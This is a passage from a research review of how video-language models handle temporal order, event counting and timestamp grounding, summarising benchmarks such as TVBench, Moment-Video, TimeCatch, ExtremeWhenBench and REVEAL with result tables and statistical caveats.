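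In 2024, the best video model scored 51.1% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 50.9% for a model built for still images and 97.3% for people. The models scored up to 89.9% on naming actions but at most 41.4% on ordering events, where chance was 32.2%. This pattern fits Rahman's later results for Qwen3-VL, in which shuffling the frames greatly reduced accuracy on questions about change but barely affected it on questions about actions.

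Cores and colleagues built the benchmark TVBench by changing the answer options. It has 2,654 questions in ten tasks, and the wrong options name things that do happen in the video. If someone walks from the kitchen to the hall, for example, the options are "from the kitchen to the hall" and "from the hall to the kitchen". Fixed templates replace wording generated by a language model, which had often revealed the answer. Models given no video or only a single frame scored within about 3 points of chance, while people scored 94.8%.

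Most models of 2024 also stayed near chance with the full video, but Tarsier-34B did not. Its results show what it looks like when a model uses order:

| TVBench task | Chance | In order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an action from its opposite | 50.0% | 84.4% | 55.6% | 19.1% |
| Direction of a scene change | 50.0% | 77.8% | 52.4% | 31.9% |
| Direction of a moving object | 25.0% | 48.3% | 18.1% | 4.3% |
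| Sequence in first-person video | 25.0% | 24.5% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| All ten tasks | 33.3% | 55.5% | 38.0% | 27.2% |

The reversed column is the most informative. Playing a clip backwards turns many actions into their opposites, so a model that follows the frames should choose the opposite label, which the benchmark marks as wrong. With two options, a score of 19.1% means that Tarsier-34B chose the opposite label 80.9% of the time, so it followed the reversed frames about as accurately as the original ones. The same model lost only half a point on NExT-QA when its frames were shuffled, but that flat score reflected the questions more than the model's ability to use order. On first-person sequences it did no better than guessing in any condition, so that ability was far from general.

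*TOMATO* (2025) has 1,484 human-annotated questions and proposes three criteria for a temporal benchmark: how much a model gains from seeing several frames instead of one, how much it loses when the frames are out of order, and how unevenly the useful information is spread over the frames. One of its questions, which *The Shape of Time* (2026) reproduces, asks which way a person's hand moved. The options are no movement, left, right, right then left, and left then right. Unordered frames would show that the hand had moved, but not which way.

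In *Vinoground*, Zhang, Cai and Lee (2024) object to testing models on reversed and spliced videos. A reversed clip may show something physically impossible, and a splice between unrelated clips is easy to spot, so a model might succeed or fail because the video looks strange. They instead collected 500 pairs of natural clips, mostly under 10 seconds long. The two captions in a pair use the same words in a different order, such as "the man eats then watches TV" and "the man watches TV then eats".

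Vinoground counts a pair as passed only if the model answers both questions about it correctly. For the text score, the model sees one clip and picks between the two captions, then does the same for the other clip. For the video score, it reads one caption and picks between the two clips, then does the same for the other caption. Random guessing passes either test 25% of the time, while a model that always picks the likelier caption, whatever the clip, never passes the text test. GPT-4o scored 10.0% on the text test when given no frames, so it mostly picked the same caption for both clips.

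With 32 frames and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o reached a text score of 59.2% and a video score of 51.0%. It passed all four parts on 35.0% of the pairs, while people did so on 90.0%.

### Shuffling frames and removing events

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 questions about very brief events, such as a ball changing direction or a button flashing on a screen. The researchers timed the decisive events for 300 of the questions, and 87.7% of those events lasted a second or less. Models were given each multiple-choice question as many times as it had options, with the options in a different order each time, and had to be right every time. The best of 34 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while people answered 84.3% of a sample correctly.

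Two experiments tested three open models. One shuffled the input frames on all 1,000 questions, and the other used the 300 annotated questions and deleted the frames that showed the decisive events.

| Model | In order (1,000) | Shuffled | Change | In order (300) | Events removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 27.3% | 19.4% | −7.9 | 30.7% | 15.7% | −15.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4% | 19.2% | −5.2 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 |
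| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 17.8% | 15.4% | −2.4 | 20.7% | 13.0% | −7.7 |

Qwen lost 29% of its correct answers when the frames were shuffled and 49% when the events were removed. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the other two models show the same ranking. These models rely more on seeing an event than on seeing it in sequence. This is partly appropriate, because some questions don't depend on order. One frame of an object falling is enough to tell whether it fell over, and shuffling left scores on such questions unchanged or slightly higher in all three models.

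Most of the loss came from questions about how many times something happened. Qwen had 79 fewer correct answers after shuffling, and 49 of those were on these questions. Its accuracy on them fell from 21.4% to 11.0%, and Gemma's fell from 17.2% to 8.1%. To count repeated actions, a model has to tell one occurrence from the next, which is hard when frames from different occurrences are mixed together. The results are good evidence that these models use frame order to separate events, but weaker evidence that they can tell which of two events came first.

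Sparse sampling explains some of the low scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five. But two annotators checked the frames that the open models received at eight frames per second and judged that 278 to 291 of the 300 samples contained enough evidence for the answer. The models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those samples correctly.

### Noticing two swapped frames

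In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) asked models directly about frame order. Their benchmark, TimeCatch, uses sequences of four to eight frames from real or simulated scenes, taken a second or more apart in most of the sources. In half of the sequences, two neighbouring frames are swapped, and the model must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a swap occurred. In a separate task, the model is told that there was a swap and has to find it. As a control, the researchers replaced one frame with random noise and asked the same kinds of question about the replacement.

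One study tested five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters on simulated collisions, driving footage and competitive diving. The best model result on any dataset was 57.4% at detecting a swap, where guessing gives 50%. People scored between 75.0% and 91.7% on a sample of 72 sequences per dataset, so the task is feasible but not trivial.

The models did much better with the noise frame, reaching 99.6% in the best case. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison exaggerates the gap, because a frame of static is much easier to notice than a swap. But on the diving clips, four of the five models detected the noise only 72% to 77% of the time, which suggests that some of them struggle with the yes-or-no format.

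The results for finding the swap are weaker than the paper's chance levels suggest. The best model was right 43.2% of the time, compared with stated chance levels of 4.3% to 13.2%. Those levels match picking any two frames at random, but a swap always involves neighbouring frames. A four-frame sequence has only three neighbouring pairs, so a model that always gave the same pair would be right a third of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B did something similar, strongly favouring the second position wherever the swap was.

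Qwen3-VL-8B stayed near chance at detecting swaps even when the swapped frames looked very different from each other, and rewording the prompt barely helped. Letting the model reason before answering helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL, particularly the 32-billion-parameter model, detected more swaps but still detected noise much better than swaps.

TimeCatch tests whether a model can notice that frames are out of order, which is a different skill from using the correct order. A model might tell from ordered frames which way a ball is moving and still not notice when two frames are swapped. However, the results suggest that small models cannot reliably judge whether a sequence is plausible.

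### Counting events in order

Counting was the task most sensitive to frame order in Moment-Video. *The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined counting under controlled conditions, using 2,190 clips, each 24 seconds long, in which a ball bounces off walls, a shape blinks, or a diagram moves from one state to the next. Each clip contains 0 to 12 events at a rate of 0.5 to 4 per second. Because software generated the clips, the researchers knew the time of every event and could compare it with the time the model reported.

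Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received one frame per second, gave the right count for 37.1% of the state-change clips, 19.6% of the bouncing-ball clips and 6.4% of the blinking clips. At one state change per second or slower, it was right on at least 8 of 10 clips at every count up to 12 events. At 1.5 per second, it was that accurate only up to 2 events.

Frame sampling would produce roughly that boundary. A state stays on screen until the next change, so one frame per second captures every state as long as the changes come no faster than that, but a blink can begin and end between two frames. The 0.2% accuracy on clips with five or more events at 2.5 or more per second is therefore mostly due to events missing from the frames the model received.

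To separate missing frames from poor counting, the researchers gave Gemini more evidence on the bouncing-ball clips:

| Input to Gemini 3.6 Flash | Correct counts |
|---|---|
| One frame per second | 19.6% |
| Four frames per second | 29.3% |
| Three frames around each bounce | 68.6% |

In the last condition, a model does not need to search, and it could even infer the answer from the number of frames, which is three times the number of bounces. Gemini was nearly perfect with up to 5 bounces, but its accuracy fell to 66% at 6 and 57% at 8, and was close to zero at 10 or more. Something other than sampling therefore limits it, probably difficulty keeping track of a long sequence.

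Baskar and colleagues also found that better counts didn't come with better timing. At four frames per second, 28.3% of all answers combined a correct count with event times that mostly didn't match the real ones. They take this as a sign that extra frames can raise scores without the model recovering the events. Gemini may instead have counted the events properly but misjudged the time of each frame when it received separate images instead of a video. That would more easily explain why its counts on short keyframe sequences were near-perfect but its timestamps were poor.

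The other model, Qwen3-VL-235B, did not count reliably over any broad range of conditions. In a check on 151 natural videos of repeated actions, correct counts again came mostly from clips with fewer than four repetitions.

### Benchmark rankings and sensitivity to order

Choosing a model that ranks high on a published benchmark may not help if frame order matters. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with video reward models, which score generated videos to help developers train video generators. They cut a video into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in place. A reward model should give the original a higher motion score than the rearranged version. People preferred the original every time.

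The best of nine reward models preferred the original video in 60.8% of 1,000 pairs, and six were at or below the 50% expected from guessing. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, chose the original in 58.9% and 57.1% of pairs. Giving the models more frames raised average accuracy by only 1.5 points, and both general-purpose models got worse.

Li and colleagues then compared the nine reward models' ranking on this test with their rankings on five published benchmarks, including TempCompass. The rank correlations were between −0.15 and +0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, and none was statistically significant. The TempCompass ranking instead correlated at +0.80 with the models' ability to tell whether a video matched its text prompt.

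This is only a limited warning about TempCompass rankings. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the test would miss a moderate relationship. Reward models also judge a video's quality instead of answering questions about it, so the result doesn't show whether TempCompass ranks ordinary video-language models by their sensitivity to order. Rahman's results on TempCompass's questions about change suggest that parts of the benchmark do measure order.

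### Why shuffling is an imperfect test

A model can use temporal information and still score the same after its frames are shuffled. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* points out that physical states can reveal the chronology. If some frames show a whole cake and others show a half-eaten one, a model that has learned how eating changes a cake can put them back in order. A model that is better at causal reasoning might therefore lose less from shuffling than a weaker one. Timestamps can also reveal the order if they stay attached to their frames.

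A drop in accuracy after shuffling is ambiguous too, because shuffled video is unlike ordinary footage and the model may fail for that reason alone. In models that merge consecutive frames, such as Qwen2.5-VL, shuffling can also blend two unrelated moments, which damages the picture as well as the order. Reversing a video keeps neighbouring frames together and has a predictable effect on the answer, so the below-chance scores on TVBench are stronger evidence that models use frame order than a fall towards chance would be.

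Shuffling the frames can also make some answers wrong and others right, and these changes offset each other in the average. If *a* is the share of questions that a model gets right only with ordered frames, and *b* is the share it gets right only with shuffled frames, order sensitivity is *a* − *b*.

Both shares also affect the uncertainty. For *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

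1.96 × √[((*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*].

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* measured order sensitivity 41 times in open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after extra training. The estimates were positive in 22 cases and negative in 17, so there was no consistent advantage from order, and the confidence interval included zero in 38 cases. But these tests could easily miss an advantage of a few points. The test sets had about 105 and 300 questions, and if 30% of answers switch between right and wrong when the frame order changes, the margin of error is about 10 points for the smaller size and 6 points for the larger.

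Moment-Video's 1,000 questions allow a firmer conclusion. The sum *a* + *b* can't exceed the sum of the two accuracies, so the margin is at most 4.2 points for Qwen 3.6-27B, 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B and 3.6 for InternVL3.5-30B-A3B. Qwen's loss of 7.9 points and Gemma's loss of 5.2 exceed their margins, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. InternVL's loss of 2.4 points could be.

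## Can models point to the moment that an answer depends on?

Models often can't locate the moment an answer depends on, even when they answer correctly. They are better at picking the right segment from a short list than at stating its start and end times, and in hour-long videos they mostly pick the wrong part. Part of the problem is how models report time, because several that give wrong timestamps recognise the event when given a short clip of it.

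### Evidence for correct answers

Scores on NExT-GQA have risen since the 2024 study, where the best system, LLoVi, answered correctly and gave a valid interval for 24.1% of questions. *Chain-of-Glimpse* reached 32.1% in 2026. It is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that, before answering, moves forward through the video and selects one object in one frame at a time. Its training rewards both correct answers and well-chosen objects. The table compares it with three earlier systems.

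| System | Acc@GQA | Mean IoP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangRepo | 17.1% | 31.3% | 18.5% |
| VideoChat-TPO | 25.5% | 35.6% | 27.7% |
| VideoMind | 28.2% | 39.0% | 31.4% |
| Chain-of-Glimpse | 32.1% | 41.0% | 31.4% |

Chain-of-Glimpse answers 77.9% of the questions correctly, but 59% of those correct answers (45.8% of all questions) come without a valid interval. That share is 75% for FrozenGQA in the 2024 study and about 12% for people.

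Some grounding methods predict almost the same interval whatever the question is. Seo and colleagues, who built GroundFormer, measured this by taking pairs of questions about the same NExT-GQA video and calculating the IoU of the two predicted intervals. The mean IoU was 85.7% for NG+ and 88.9% for CRA-GQA, two earlier methods, compared with 21.3% for the labelled segments. Both methods encode the video without using the question, then add the question as a single token among all the frame tokens and pool everything together, so the question has little effect on the interval.

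GroundFormer's intervals for different questions overlap by 28.2%, which is close to the true figure. But the correlation between its overlaps and the true ones is only 0.121, so its intervals differ between questions, but not in the way the true intervals do. If the predicted interval hardly depends on the question, it can't depend much on whether the model interpreted the question correctly. This may be why, for both GroundFormer and FrozenGQA, valid intervals came with correct answers barely more often than chance would predict.

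### Choosing a segment and stating one

The 2024 study found that GPT-4o grounded few of its answers. *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three later commercial models, all from 2025 and no longer current: OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Annotators marked the time segments and outlined the objects that support the answers to 1,298 questions about 348 NExT-QA videos. For each question, the model does three separate multiple-choice tasks. It picks the answer, the supporting segment from four candidates written as start and end times, and the supporting object from four images with different objects outlined.

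| Model | Answer | Segment | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| o3 | 81.2% | 50.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 78.8% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 70.9% | 81.3% |

The three models answer almost equally well but differ widely in identifying the supporting evidence. Assuming each model either identified the correct segment or guessed evenly among the four options, o3 identified it on about 34% of questions, compared with 72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But o3 was the best of the three at picking the object, so its weakness is specific to timing. It may well have detected the relevant event but failed to match it to a timestamp.

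These scores don't show how often a model got both the answer and the segment right on the same question. For o3, that rate must be between 32% and 51%. A language model wrote the incorrect segment options, so some may be easy to rule out without the video, as the options in older datasets were.

In a harder version, with 2,706 questions from other datasets, the model has to answer and state the times itself. Answer accuracy was between 81% and 84%. The mean IoU of the stated segments was 42.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.6% for o3 and 27.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash therefore ranked last at stating a segment, although it was the best of the three at choosing one. The two versions use different videos, so this only suggests a real reversal, but other studies have found the same gap between recognising a moment and reporting it.

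A model may use evidence that it fails to name. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues pixelated the objects that annotators had marked as evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 61.1%, while pixelating other regions lowered it to 76.4%. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern. Both models therefore draw on the marked objects for about a fifth of the questions, and still answer most of the rest correctly without seeing those objects clearly.

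### Checking a model against its own claim

A model that has really located an event should give the same interval when the description is reworded, follow the event if it is moved to another point in the video, and confirm afterwards that the event happened there. *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension* (Jung, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tests these expectations using event descriptions from two moment-localisation datasets. Charades-STA has indoor clips of about 30 seconds, and ActivityNet Captions has videos of about two minutes.

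The researchers first ask for the interval and keep only the queries on which the model's prediction has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. They then run four checks:

- **Rephrasing.** GPT-4o-mini rewrites the description in three ways, for example by replacing words or switching from active to passive. The new interval should match the model's first one.
- **Shifting.** The researchers move the event's frames, in their original order, to another place in the video. The new place overlaps the old one by only 20% on average, and the model should now name the new place.
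- **Verifying the whole claim.** The model gets its own interval back and has to say whether the event happens there. Some questions describe a slightly different event or ask whether the event is missing, so a model that always says yes scores about 50%.
- **Verifying the parts.** The model answers yes-or-no questions about details, such as whether the girl is outside or whether she is raking leaves.

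The table covers the 707 Charades-STA queries. The first column gives the share of queries for which the model's first interval was right, and the other columns give the share of those queries that passed each check.

| Model | First interval right | Rephrased | Shifted | Whole claim | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 14.4% | 89.2% | 8.8% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| VTimeLLM | 27.3% | 83.2% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 49.8% |
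| TimeChat | 30.5% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 45.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 74.3% | 32.8% | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 65.8% | 70.8% |

Rephrasing did little harm, but the open models rarely tracked an event when it was shifted. Video-ChatGPT passed 89.2% of the rephrasing checks and 8.8% of the shifting checks, as one would expect from a model that tends to give the same interval whatever the content. Two other open models, VideoChat2 and Video-LLaVA, predicted nearly the same times before and after the shift, with a mean IoU between the two predictions of 0.77 and 0.80, respectively. Gemini's mean IoU was 0.36.

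The low shifting scores partly reflect lucky first answers. Video-ChatGPT's first interval was right on only about 100 of the 707 queries, and some of those hits probably came from an interval the model gives habitually, which no longer fits once the event is moved. The check is therefore a good test of whether a model's accuracy came from the video, but a poor measure of how stable its real detections are.

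The open models in the table scored at or below chance on the verification checks, including TimeChat and VTimeLLM, which were trained specifically to report times. VTG-LLM, also trained for this, confirmed its whole claim only 23.1% of the time, and Jung and colleagues suspect that specialising in timestamps damaged its ability to answer questions. GPT-4o and Gemini did better but still gave contradictory answers for about a third of the moments they had located correctly.

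### Training models to be consistent

Jung and colleagues first tried prompting the models to describe the video before answering, which helped TimeChat on the Charades-STA queries but made Video-LLaMA worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the target dataset raised TimeChat's localisation accuracy from 30.5% to 55.8%, but the rate at which it confirmed the whole claim about its own predicted time fell from 45.9% to 30.0%.

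Their remedy, VTune, adds training examples that contain mistakes. Some pair the correct interval with an altered description, such as "eating dinner" instead of "cooking", which the model has to notice and correct. Others pair a correct description with the wrong interval, and the model has to supply the right one.

| TimeChat on Charades-STA queries | First interval right | Rephrased | Shifted | Whole claim | Parts |
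|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.5% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 45.9% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8% | 91.3% | 18.9% | 30.0% | 46.2% |
| VTune | 76.2% | 90.8% | 47.5% | 58.8% | 55.7% |

VTune greatly improved localisation and made the model much better at following shifted events. Most of the improvement on shifted events came from the examples with wrong intervals, since the shifting score was 20.4% without them. Video-LLaMA gained less and still passed only 20.0% of the shifting checks after VTune.

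VTune improved localisation far more than it improved the models' ability to consistently verify their own answers. After VTune, verification pass rates were between 51.5% and 61.1% across both models and both datasets, compared with about 50% for a model that always says yes. The share of all queries on which TimeChat both located the event and confirmed it rose from 14.0% to 44.8%, mainly because it located more events.

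### Output format

Language models may give wrong times because they write them as text. A model writes "10.3 seconds" piece by piece, and the usual training objective treats every wrong piece as equally wrong, so it does not favor a close answer over a distant one.

Jin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?*, compared three output formats on the same five models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used the same 1.2 million training examples and 32 frames per video in every case:

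- **Text.** The model writes the start and end times in ordinary words and digits.
- **Time tokens.** The model writes the times with a separate vocabulary of 13 symbols that it uses only for times and scores.
- **Continuous decoding.** The model produces one special token, and a small network converts its internal activations into probabilities over 33 evenly spaced points in the video, once for the start and once for the end. The predicted time is the average of the points, weighted by their probabilities.

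For example, if continuous decoding gives equal probability to starts at 9.4 and 11.3 seconds, it predicts a start of about 10.3 seconds. The training objective for continuous decoding also rewards overlap with the true interval, so the comparison varies both the training objective and the output format.

On Charades-STA, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an R@0.5 of 25.6% with text, 37.1% with time tokens and 66.8% with continuous decoding. Continuous decoding scored highest at every model size. It also gained more from extra frames. Going from 8 to 64 frames raised a 2.2-billion-parameter model to a mean IoU of 49.8%, while the text version levelled off at around 20%.

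Jin and colleagues then classified the errors of three systems, one for each format, counting any prediction with an IoU below 0.5 as an error. For VTimeLLM, which writes text, 61.4% of the errors were intervals that didn't overlap the true one at all, which they call temporal hallucination. The figure was 54.1% for TRACE, which uses time tokens, and 29.3% for DisTime, which uses continuous decoding. Another 66.5% of DisTime's errors were intervals in the right place with poor boundaries. They classified some disjoint intervals as misunderstood queries instead, such as confusing opening a cabinet with closing it, so the true share of disjoint intervals is somewhat higher.

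These figures are shares of each system's errors, and the systems differ in how many errors they make. In their published versions, VTimeLLM misses the 0.5 threshold on 72.5% of Charades-STA queries and DisTime on 39.7%. If the classified errors are typical of those versions, VTimeLLM points to a completely wrong moment on about 45% of all queries and DisTime on about 12%. But the published systems also differ in their language models and training data, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

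### Asking yes or no about short clips

Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026), in *Your VLM Already Knows When*, left the models untrained and changed the question. Instead of asking when an event happens, they showed the model one short clip after another and asked whether the clip showed the event. On Charades-STA the method works as follows:

1. It places 12 clips of three frames each at equal distances through the video. For each one it asks "Does this clip show" the event, and records the probability that the model gives to "yes".
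2. It keeps up to three clips with the highest probabilities and examines eight more positions around each.
3. It combines the two rounds of scores and takes the best position.
4. It returns a window of eight seconds centred on that position.

The comparison condition gave the same models 16 frames and the length of the video, and asked for the start and end times.

| Model | R@0.5, asked for times | R@0.5, asked yes or no |
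|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1% | 47.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2.3% | 39.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 3.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4% | 56.8% |

When asked for times, InternVL2 failed because it usually returned the whole video, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave no readable pair of times on 69% of queries. But in 80.5% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance, InternVL2 gave a higher probability of "yes" to a clip of the true event than to another clip of the same length from the same video.

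When Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses its own video pipeline, which gives it the time of each frame, it scores 53.6%, 3.2 points below the yes-or-no method. The 28-point gain is therefore mostly over a version of the model that lacked its usual input. Huang and colleagues had no such pipeline to compare against for the other three models, so the larger gains for those models may also overstate what the method adds.

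The eight-second window also helps. It is the average event length in the Charades-STA training data, rounded up, so the method uses some knowledge of the dataset even though it trains nothing. If the window has width *W* and sits exactly on the centre of an event of length *g*, the best possible IoU is

min(*W*, *g*) / max(*W*, *g*).

An eight-second window can reach an IoU of 0.5 only for events between 4 and 16 seconds long. This suits Charades-STA, but event lengths vary widely in ActivityNet Captions, where the method used an 80-second window and reached only 26.7%. For events between 45 and 110 seconds long, the best position fell inside the event at least 92% of the time, but the final interval met that threshold in only 50% to 56% of cases.

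The experiments also suggest a reason for the poor verification scores that Jung and colleagues measured. Huang and colleagues found that the model said "no" to 88.3% of clips, although 27.9% of the clips came from inside the event. These answers missed about three quarters of the clips from inside the event. But the probability of "yes" was higher for those clips, with a median of 0.202 compared with 0.042 for other clips. The clip with the highest probability was inside the event in 66% of videos. A model can rank moments well while giving unreliable yes-or-no answers, and Jung and colleagues scored only the answers.

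Jung and colleagues gave the model the whole video and referred to the moment by its times, whereas the yes-or-no method shows the model only the clip. With only the clip, the model doesn't have to find seconds 10 to 20 in its input, which may be the harder part.

The yes-or-no method does not enable models to tell when an event begins. Scores fell by about 45 points when the question was whether an event starts in a clip instead of whether the clip shows it. A good score is also not evidence that a model is sensitive to the order of events, because the method judges each clip separately.

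A model's confidence doesn't show which of its stated times are wrong. For TimeChat, VTG-LLM and LITA, which also reports timestamps, 77% to 80% of the wrong predictions had low entropy, meaning the model gave its stated times much higher probability than the alternatives.

### Hour-long videos

Charades-STA pairs each query with a 30-second clip, so even a poor search has a fair chance of landing near the event. *Natural-Language Temporal Grounding in Hour-Long Videos is a Search Problem* (Seo and Kim, 2026) introduces ExtremeWhenBench to test search in much longer videos. It has 2,273 questions about 194 videos that average 75.7 minutes, and half of the events last nine seconds or less. A typical question is "When does a man jump from a boat into the ocean then snorkel?"

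The researchers also tested CLIP, an older model that scores how well a single image matches a sentence. They ran it on one frame per second and turned the scores into an interval with a simple threshold rule.

| Model | Mean IoU, Charades-STA | Mean IoU, ExtremeWhenBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.579 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.466 | 0.115 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.299 | 0.013 |
| CLIP | 0.332 | 0.269 |

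CLIP did better than every video-language model on the long videos, although it does not model motion or order. GPT-5.4's score is mostly a result of receiving only 64 frames, or one every 71 seconds, so most nine-second events fell between two frames. Qwen3.5-9B received up to 2,048 frames, about one every 2.2 seconds, and its score was still rising at that limit.

Seo and Kim cut each video to a window around the true event and widened the window step by step, to separate finding the right region from setting the boundaries. Qwen3.5-9B received 768 frames at each width.

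| Length of window | Mean IoU, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.572 |
| 1 minute | 0.541 |
| 5 minutes | 0.466 |
| 10 minutes | 0.381 |
| 20 minutes | 0.265 |
| 40 minutes | 0.098 |
| Full video | 0.053 |

The model locates events well in half a minute of video and gets steadily worse as the video gets longer. Sparse frames explain part of the decline, since frames from the full video are almost six seconds apart. They can't explain the drop at ten minutes, where a nine-second event still covers about 11 frames. But the event is always in the middle of the window, so a model that tends to guess the middle would score higher on short windows than its ability to locate events justifies.

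Seo and Kim then sampled 100 of Qwen3.5-9B's worst failures and had GPT-5.4 classify them. Predictions more than five minutes from the true event counted as search failures, and closer ones as localisation failures. Search failures made up 85% of the sample and localisation failures 11%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that guessed at random would produce almost the same split. Two random points in a 76-minute video lie within five minutes of each other only about 13% of the time. The figures do show that the failed predictions carry little information about where the event was, but they don't show why. A model that skipped the right region and a model that looked at it without recognising the event would both end up in the search category.

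To give the model stronger evidence, Seo and Kim first use CLIP to pick the three best-matching places in the video. Qwen3.5-9B then receives about six minutes of footage around them and states the interval. This retrieve-then-ground method scored 0.354. Seo and Kim report a 6.7-fold improvement, but their baseline is a run of Qwen3.5-9B with 768 frames, which scored 0.053. The improvement is about 3.2-fold over the model's best run, which scored 0.110, and about a third over CLIP alone.

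Retrieving ten candidate places, about 20 minutes of footage, lowered the score to 0.295 because the model again had a long stretch to search. Retrieving only the single best place gave a score of 0.302, and that footage contained the true event for 81.6% of the questions.

The benchmark slightly favours CLIP because Seo and Kim reviewed the 164 questions for which none of CLIP's ten best places contained the event and removed 102 of them as faulty. That was only 4% of the candidate questions, and an earlier filter had marked down questions that a single frame could answer, so the bias is unlikely to explain CLIP's lead.

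### Whether the explanations conflict

The three 2026 studies attribute the failures to the output format, the form of the question and the search through a long video, but they agree that models recognise many events in a short clip. Where the studies seem to conflict, they differ mostly in the models they tested and the length of the videos.

Text output doesn't always limit accuracy on short clips. Qwen3.5-9B writes its times as text and reaches a mean IoU of 0.579 on Charades-STA, while the best model with continuous decoding in the comparison by Jin and colleagues reached 0.571. Jin and colleagues kept the input side fixed and left the effect of placing timestamps between frames as an open question. Wang and colleagues think such timestamps are the likely reason Qwen3-VL states temporal evidence better than Qwen2.5-VL. Text output seems to be a serious handicap for models that receive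 little information about time, but a small one for models that receive it clearly.

The yes-or-no method can be used on both short clips and long videos because it works by searching. Its score falls from 56.8% on Charades-STA to 13.0% on TACoS, whose cooking videos average 6.7 minutes. The method checked 96 positions in each TACoS video, and Huang and colleagues calculate a 91% chance that at least one of them lay inside the event, so skipped sections probably don't explain the low score. Yet the position it chose was inside the event only 27% to 39% of the time. The event's clip has to score higher than every other clip, and a long cooking video has many clips that look alike.

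That result counts against a sharp division between search and recognition. Seo and Kim argue that the difficulty in hour-long videos is finding the region, not recognising the event. But on TACoS the method searched every clip and still picked the wrong one, because its judgements of single clips were not reliable enough to identify one clip among 96. A model working on longer videos needs both a way to search the whole video and finer recognition than a 30-second clip demands. The benefit of retrieval fits this reading, since retrieval reduces the number of places where the model can go wrong.

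The yes-or-no method also requires far more computation for long videos. It calls the model 36 times for a Charades-STA clip, but at the same spacing, an average ExtremeWhenBench video would need about 1,800 calls for the first round alone. A lightweight matcher such as CLIP therefore makes sense as a first stage. Gemini's newer agentic mode, which requests segments as it needs them, is another way to reduce computation, but Seo and Kim ran Gemini 3.5 Flash with ordinary automatic sampling.

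The clip-by-clip and retrieval methods both need a description of the event to compare with the footage, but the questions in NExT-GQA often don't describe the event that answers them. If the question is why the baby cried, either method would probably return the crying instead of the fall.

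## Is the temporal information missing inside the model, or present and ignored?

Both seem to happen, but there is better evidence that models have temporal information and don't use it than that they never receive it. For example, one recent open model does no better than guessing when asked whether an object is speeding up or slowing down, yet a simple classifier can read the answer from the model's internal activations. The evidence for missing information comes mostly from a single model family and depends on where the researchers looked.

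The difference affects which fixes could work. If the vision encoder discards a signal, no change to the language model can recover it. If the signal reaches the language model but doesn't affect the answer, further training or a different output format might be enough. The yes-or-no experiments by Huang and colleagues suggested the second case for some events, because models that gave useless timestamps could still rank short clips correctly.

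Researchers look inside a model in two main ways. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations at one stage to predict a fact about the input, such as whether the video runs forwards or backwards. If the probe succeeds, that stage carries the fact in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. An attention knockout stops some tokens from drawing information from others. If the answers get worse, the model was using that route.

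### The REVEAL tests

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this distinction in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They call it an encoding failure when a model never forms a usable representation of a signal, and a prior override when the model forms one but something else outweighs it, such as a user's claim, the wording of the question or an expectation about how events usually unfold. In each of REVEAL's five tests, relying on such a shortcut gives a different answer from the one the video supports.

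Two tests target encoding failures. The camera-motion test uses software to pan, tilt or zoom across a static scene and asks the model which of six motions it shows. For the fragment test, the researchers replaced every frame of NExT-QA videos with four copies, each showing only 24 of 128 vertical strips on a black background. The visible strips change from copy to copy, so a viewer can piece the scene together.

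The other three tests target overrides. In the false-claim test, a user claims to have studied the video carefully but describes it wrongly, and the model answers AGREE or DISAGREE. In the recipe test, the researchers rearrange the cooking steps, black out the video or substitute unrelated footage, then ask the model which step came first or last, or in what order the steps came. In the anomaly test, they alter household videos and ask the model to describe each one and report anything odd. Spatial anomalies include an inserted object or a colour tint, and temporal ones include shuffled frames or a missing stretch.

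Sethuraman and colleagues tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier, though only the anomaly test covers all of them.

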